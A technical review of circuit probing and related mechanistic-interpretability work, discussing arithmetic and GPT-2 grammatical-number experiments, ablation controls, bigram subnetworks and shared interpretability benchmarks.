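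### Why a probe finds b² and circuit probing does not

Computing a² + b requires b but not b², so b² is a good test of whether a method reports variables that the model doesn't compute. On the fully trained model, linear probes decoded b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% that a block would get by identifying only the token b. Boundless DAS found no causal role for b² at any stage of training.

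The linear probe succeeds because it can do the squaring itself. The attention block has to bring b to the last token, so the vectors there differ for each of the 113 values of b. A linear probe with 113 outputs over a 128-dimensional vector has 14,464 weights, enough to learn a lookup table that, for example, maps both 7 and 106 to 49, even though the model represents them differently. The same explanation probably applies to a² early in training, since even randomly initialized vectors differ between tokens.

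A mask has much less freedom, because masking whole neurons means keeping or removing each of the 512 columns in the attention block's two matrices (384 in one and 128 in the other). To score well on b², the mask would have to select columns whose outputs are nearly the same for 7 and 106, for 8 and 105, and for all other pairs that sum to 113. If the model never learned to treat the numbers in each pair alike, probably no such set of columns exists.

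This also explains why linear probes did well in the second experiment and badly in the third. The irrelevant variable in the second depended on a number the model didn't have to use at all, while in the third it depended on a number the model used for something else. The third situation seems much more common in language, where a word's grammatical number, meaning and sound all depend on the same token. In such cases, a linear probe's success is weak evidence that the model computes the probed property.

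To test whether the clustering loss could explain the difference instead, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe with a similar loss and the same nearest-neighbor scoring. This probe had low accuracy throughout. It still separated relevant from irrelevant variables in the first two experiments, but not in the third. They also moved the ordinary probes from the residual stream to the attention block's output, which barely changed the results. The difference therefore seems to arise because the mask can only select from weights the model already has.

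The failure on b² makes the success on a² more convincing, because the same method applied to the same block could not construct a square that the model did not need. The early checkpoints are further evidence that the mask cannot assemble a² from arbitrary weights. If it could, the score should have been high at the start of training, as it was for linear probes.

### What the ablations add

The ablations are much weaker evidence than the scores. In the third experiment, removing the circuit that the search returned for b² destroyed the model's performance, just as removing the circuit for a² did. (In the MLP block, ablating either circuit did less and less harm as training went on.)

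A reasonable guess is that the b² circuit groups its outputs by b instead of computing b². Inputs with the same b always have the same b², and the loss allows several clusters per label, so this grouping is enough to lower the loss even if 7 and 106, which share a b² label, end up in separate clusters. Training would then keep the columns that carry b and drop those that carry a. The resulting circuit would score about 50% on b², and removing it would leave the model without the information about b that it needs.

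For a + b in the first experiment, grouping by a alone or by b alone doesn't help, since every sum occurs with every value of a. No column is worth keeping, so even a tiny sparsity penalty empties the circuit. An empty circuit is therefore good evidence that the search found nothing, but the circuit may not be empty when the model doesn't compute the variable, if some simpler property, like the identity of b, partly predicts that variable.

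This also bears on the ablation of the a² circuit. In a one-layer model, information about a can reach the last token only through attention, so removing whatever carries a was bound to destroy performance. The drop from 100% to 0.8% confirms that the circuit matters, but it doesn't show that the model squares a.

The size of the circuits adds to the problem. A circuit with 53.3% of the 512 columns contains 273 of them, and ablating a random set of that size might do just as much damage. Lepori and colleagues ran no random ablations in the arithmetic experiments. They couldn't have drawn an equally large set from the 239 columns outside the circuit, but they could have drawn one from the whole block, or raised the penalty until the circuit was small enough to draw the control from outside it. They could also have ablated the a² circuit and checked whether the block's output still carried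 b². If it did, this would show that the ablation had removed one number's contribution rather than broken the block.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) proposes formal tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behavior, how localized the behavior is, and whether the circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no superfluous parts. The paper applies the tests to six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers matched it to varying degrees. The tests would need some adaptation for the a² circuit, which computes one variable rather than the whole behavior, but that circuit takes up more than half of the block and so is unlikely to be minimal.

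With the same settings and the same block, circuit probing returned nothing for a + b and a − b. This is the best evidence that the search doesn't keep weights indiscriminately, even though it returned about half the block for a². It doesn't show that all 273 of those columns are needed for a².

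## GPT-2, and what later research shows

Nobody can list all the algorithms that GPT-2 might use to predict the next word, so the language experiment has no known answer to check against. Lepori and colleagues looked for grammatical number in two English dependencies, subject-verb agreement and the agreement between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to (its referent), as in "the consultants injured themselves".

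The sentence openings came from templates that Marvin and Linzen published in 2018 to test the grammar of language models. For each dependency, the training examples and the standard test examples had one distractor noun, as in "the farmers that the taxi driver admires". A harder test set, not used in training, had two distractors, as in "the customer that the skaters like and the ministers hate". GPT-2 passes an agreement item if it gives the correct verb, "is" or "are", a higher score than the other. For reflexives, the choice is between "themselves" and "himself" or, in a second run, between "themselves" and "herself". Guessing would get about half of the items right.

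The reflexive pronoun has to match the first noun in sentences like "the consultants that the parents loved doubted" and the second noun in sentences like "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt". A circuit that tracked only the order of the nouns would therefore fail on one of these patterns.

### Which blocks matter

The table shows where Lepori and colleagues located each variable, based on their ablations. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 Medium has 24, numbered from 0.

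| Variable and position | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's number, just before the verb | Attention, layer 6 | No clear circuit |
| Referent's number, just before the pronoun | Attention, layer 6 | Attention, layer 7 |
| A noun's own number, at that noun | MLP, layer 0 | MLP, layer 1 |

In GPT-2 Small, ablating the circuit in layer 6's attention block lowered accuracy on both dependencies more than ablating the circuit in any other block. Lepori and colleagues call the drop substantial but don't give a number. Accuracy also fell on sentences with two distractors, so the circuit isn't specific to the sentence patterns in the training set. Ablating five random sets of neurons, each the same size as the circuit, did not hurt accuracy. These sets came from outside the circuit, so the circuit can make up at most half of the block, unlike the circuit for a² in the arithmetic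 model.

They also listed GPT-2's 15 most likely next tokens for two openings. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model's list includes "were", "are" and "have". When the circuit is ablated, "are" and "have" drop off the list, and "was" and "is" rank above "were". The rest of the list still looks like plausible English, which suggests that the ablation did not simply break the model.

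After "The book from the executives", the change goes the other way, and "were" and "are" replace "was" and "is". In both cases the ablated model seems to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. Two examples are weak evidence, but the pattern is easy to test. If it holds, accuracy should fall below 50% when that noun and the subject differ in number, and stay high when they match. That would be much more specific evidence than a drop in average accuracy, because general damage should lower accuracy on both kinds of sentence.

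### When the number reaches the last word

Most attention blocks had good nearest-neighbor accuracy for the subject's or referent's number, but MLP blocks did well only from the middle of the network onward. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP scores rose after layer 6. An MLP block takes input only from its own position, so Lepori and colleagues suggest that the information is in the residual stream at the last word only after layer 6's attention block.

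The "not before" part is hard to reconcile with the paper's own linear probes, which decoded the number early in the network and stayed at ceiling from then on. The high scores of earlier attention blocks also count against it, since later MLP blocks can read anything an attention block writes to the residual stream. All of these results fit a weaker reading, in which some trace of the number arrives early, perhaps mixed with the distractor's number, and layer 6 makes it prominent enough for MLP neurons to separate the two.

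On this reading, removing the circuit in layer 6 leaves the early trace in place, yet GPT-2 Small gets worse at agreement. So although a linear probe can read the early trace well, the trace is apparently not enough for the model to choose the verb, which probing alone could not show.

### Two circuits in one block

The agreement and reflexive circuits in layer 6 share very few neurons, which surprised Lepori and colleagues. In many reflexive sentences the referent is also the subject, so one might have expected a single circuit to compute the subject's number for both. The same three attention heads (0, 3 and 7) still appear to matter most in both circuits.

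The circuits for agreement and reflexives may overlap so little because GPT-2 handles the two dependencies separately. But many different sets of neurons might also be able to separate singular from plural, with each training run finding one of them. One could test this by training two masks for the same variable on different halves of the sentences. If those two circuits also barely overlapped, the small overlap between agreement and reflexives would be weak evidence that GPT-2 handles them separately.

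Another useful test would be to ablate the reflexive circuit and measure subject-verb agreement, then do the reverse. This would also be a stricter control than ablating random neurons, because both circuits are trained selections from the same block and draw on the same heads. The paper reports neither test.

### The missing circuit in GPT-2 Medium

For reflexives, GPT-2 Medium largely repeats the pattern of the smaller model, with the circuit in layer 7's attention block. Lepori and colleagues describe this as a middle layer, though it is only a third of the way through the network. For subject-verb agreement, no ablation caused a large drop, but ablating the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18 each caused a small one. The MLP blocks' scores rose after layer 7, much as they did after layer 6 in the smaller model.

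Lepori and colleagues suggest redundancy as the explanation. This is plausible, and they could have tested it by ablating the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together. If either circuit can compensate for the loss of the other, ablating both should cause a much larger drop than the two small drops combined. Without that test, it is hard to tell whether the circuits are redundant or the search picked the wrong neurons in the larger model.

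### Extracting a noun's number

Lepori and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 first computes a noun's number (singular or plural). They used sentence openings such as "the farmer near the parents" and trained masks at the last noun, "parents", to sort outputs by that noun's number. They then ablated the circuit and tested whether GPT-2 could still match the verb to the subject, "farmer".

This design is clever because the mask was never trained with the subject's number as its label. If ablating a circuit trained on "parents" makes the model fail on "farmer", the circuit probably does something for nouns in general. Ablating the circuits reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance in both models, while random ablations did little harm. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the circuit in the MLP block of either layer 0 or layer 1 caused a large drop. The researchers focused on layer 1, where random ablations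 did less harm.

The weak point is that early MLP blocks prepare the input for all later layers, so a circuit there might extract number, or it might do something more basic that the model needs in order to handle nouns at all. The paper prints next-token lists only for the layer 6 ablation, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

### A random control is not enough

Later work on masks gives a reason to take this worry seriously. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) used the same mask training as circuit probing on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They looked for weights that could reproduce bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current token alone, when all other weights were set to zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). The subnetwork's surprisal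 for each token, a measure of how improbable it rated that token, had a correlation of 0.959 with the surprisal from a true bigram model.

More of these weights were in the first MLP block than in any other. When Chang and Bergen ablated them from the full model, its language ability collapsed and it repeated a single common token. Ablating random subnetworks with the same size and distribution across blocks had almost no effect.

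A circuit in an early MLP block can therefore easily pass the random control while being essential to nearly everything the model does. The control shows only that the chosen weights matter more than average, not that they matter for grammatical number in particular, so the circuit in layer 0 especially needs testing on a task that doesn't depend on number.

Chang and Bergen also distinguish whether a circuit is necessary for a behavior, which ablation tests, from whether it is sufficient. To test sufficiency, they propose adding the circuit to a minimal network whose behavior researchers already understand and checking whether the expected behavior appears. Nearest-neighbor accuracy is only a partial test of sufficiency, because all the earlier blocks run intact and may do most of the computation.

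### How much can a mask invent?

Circuit probing refused to find b² in the arithmetic model, which suggested that a mask cannot easily construct a variable the network does not compute. Chang and Bergen found a case where masks came close to doing so. They gave randomly initialized networks the token embeddings and output embeddings of trained models, left everything else random, and searched again. These are the correlations with bigram predictions, with no sparsity penalty:

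| Network | Trained | Random | Random, with trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 Small (retrained copy) | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

The embeddings alone were not enough (0.628 for Pythia-1B), so mask training found useful structure in random weights. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that one might consider mask training too strong a probe, but reply that ablating their subnetworks ruins the trained model and that the subnetworks overlap heavily with those that best preserve the model's own predictions.

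Circuit probing has far less freedom than Chang and Bergen's method, which masked about 85 million individual weights in GPT-2 Small. In an attention block of that model, circuit probing has only 3,072 columns to keep or remove. But separating singular from plural is far easier than predicting a whole vocabulary, and 3,072 on/off choices still outnumber the 2,000 training examples. The arithmetic masks had only 512 such choices and had to separate 57 labels, so their failure on b² does not guarantee that a mask in GPT-2 would fail to separate singular from plural if the model didn't compute that distinction.

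Testing on held-out sentences would expose a mask that had memorized its training examples, but not one that computed grammatical number from parts that GPT-2 uses for something else. A better control would keep GPT-2's trained embeddings, randomize the weights in its blocks and repeat the search. This matters most for the circuit in the first MLP block, since the embedding of "parents" may already mark it as plural before any block runs. Lepori and colleagues report no such control for their language models.

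Chang and Bergen's results also help explain the large circuits in the arithmetic experiments. Without a sparsity penalty, most of their subnetworks kept about half of the weights, apparently because training put little pressure on most weights to be kept or dropped. The a² circuit's 53.3% is close enough to half to suspect the same cause. The circuits in GPT-2 Small seem less affected. Two random halves of a block would share about half of their neurons, but the agreement and reflexive circuits share very few.

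### Removing a variable or replacing it

Mondorf and colleagues searched for circuits in a model trained to edit strings, replacing the discarded activations with either zeros or their averages. The circuits found with zeros reproduced the full model's behavior less faithfully, and even the highly faithful ones contained notably different neurons from those found with averages. So which neurons a circuit contains depends partly on the replacement values. Circuit probing uses zeros during both training and ablation. Repeating the GPT-2 search with averages would show how much that choice affects the result.

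Removing a variable may also be a weaker test than changing its value. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, scored interventions on completeness (how thoroughly they transform the target property) and selectivity (how little they disturb other properties). Every method they tested showed a tradeoff between the two. Interventions that erase a property were far less complete than those that switch it to another value. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a large difference in reliability even between an erasing method and a switching method that were otherwise almost identical, so the type of intervention itself may cause the difference.

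These results concern edits to vectors, so they apply directly to the baselines in the circuit probing paper. Amnesic probing is of the weaker, erasing type, which makes outperforming it less impressive. Counterfactual embeddings are of the stronger type, yet they were almost uninformative in the paper's arithmetic experiments, so the general ranking evidently does not hold for every method and model.

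Circuit probing's ablation also removes information without replacing it. By the standard of Canby and colleagues, the removal is probably quite incomplete in GPT-2 Small, because the number can still be read from what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. This incompleteness is less of a flaw than it would be in amnesic probing, because circuit probing is meant to test whether this block's contribution matters.

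### Why one cannot swap in a new value

Lepori and colleagues leave swapping a variable's value for future work, because nobody yet understands how circuits in the same block combine. In an MLP block, for example, the mask selects columns in two successive matrices. Columns in the first produce hidden values, and columns in the second determine which coordinates of the residual stream the block writes to. Suppose circuits A and B have different hidden values and coordinates. When they run together, A's hidden values also affect B's coordinates, and B's affect A's, which doesn't happen when either runs alone. The combined output is therefore not the sum of the separate outputs, so one cannot replace A's contribution by subtracting it and adding another. Attention blocks are further complicated because a head's queries and keys interact before it copies anything.

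Mondorf and colleagues combined circuits by taking the union of their masks. Each circuit covered a whole string operation across the entire model, not a single variable within a block. Neither the circuit for "repeat" (output the string twice) nor the one for "reverse" could perform "echo", which outputs the string and then its last symbol again, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The union of "swap" and "reverse" reached only 33% on a third operation, "shift", and 45% on "reverse", where the "reverse" circuit alone reached 96%.

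The gains suggest that circuits contain reusable parts, but the losses seem more important for circuit probing. Swapping a variable's value requires predicting what circuits will do when combined. Adding one circuit's neurons to another can disrupt what the second one did, and the 78% for "echo" seems hard to predict from the two circuits separately.

Both follow-up studies build on the mask training rather than on circuit probing itself, and neither cites the circuit probing paper. Mondorf and colleagues cite *Break It Down*, and Chang and Bergen cite both *Break It Down* and NeuroSurgeon.

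### Shared benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. It has two tracks, one for finding the circuit behind a behavior and one for locating a causal variable. In the initial results, the best methods for finding circuits were learned masks and attribution, which estimates each component's importance.

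*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB. One team used edge pruning, which learns a mask over the connections between components, and started the mask from attribution scores instead of from scratch. On GPT-2 Small, with sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something, this method scored 2.43 on a measure of how well circuits of various sizes preserve the right answer. Averaging attribution scores without the mask scored 2.11. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 (half a billion parameters), both versions scored 1.88. Circuit probing starts every neuron at half strength, so a better starting point might help it too, at least in some models.

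The variable track uses the same kind of swap test as causal abstraction analysis. The baselines included DAS and a learned mask that skips the rotation and chooses among the original coordinates. For the continent of a city in Llama-3.1 8B, DAS succeeded on 83% of swaps at its best layer and the mask on 80%. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, DAS did better in Llama (65% to 58%) and the mask did better in Gemma-2 2B (43% to 35%). In these comparisons, choosing among individual coordinates, as circuit probing does when it masks a block's output columns, lowered the success rate by at most 7 percentage points.

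The competition's new entries added nonlinear functions to DAS and reached 89% on the continent variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. The b² test is one such control and would be worth running on these methods.

No team entered circuit probing in either track, and Arad and colleagues do not cite it. It would fit neither track without changes. The circuit track scores a whole behavior across the network, while circuit probing returns one variable's neurons in one block. The variable track would suit it better, but an entry there must be able to set the variable to a new value.
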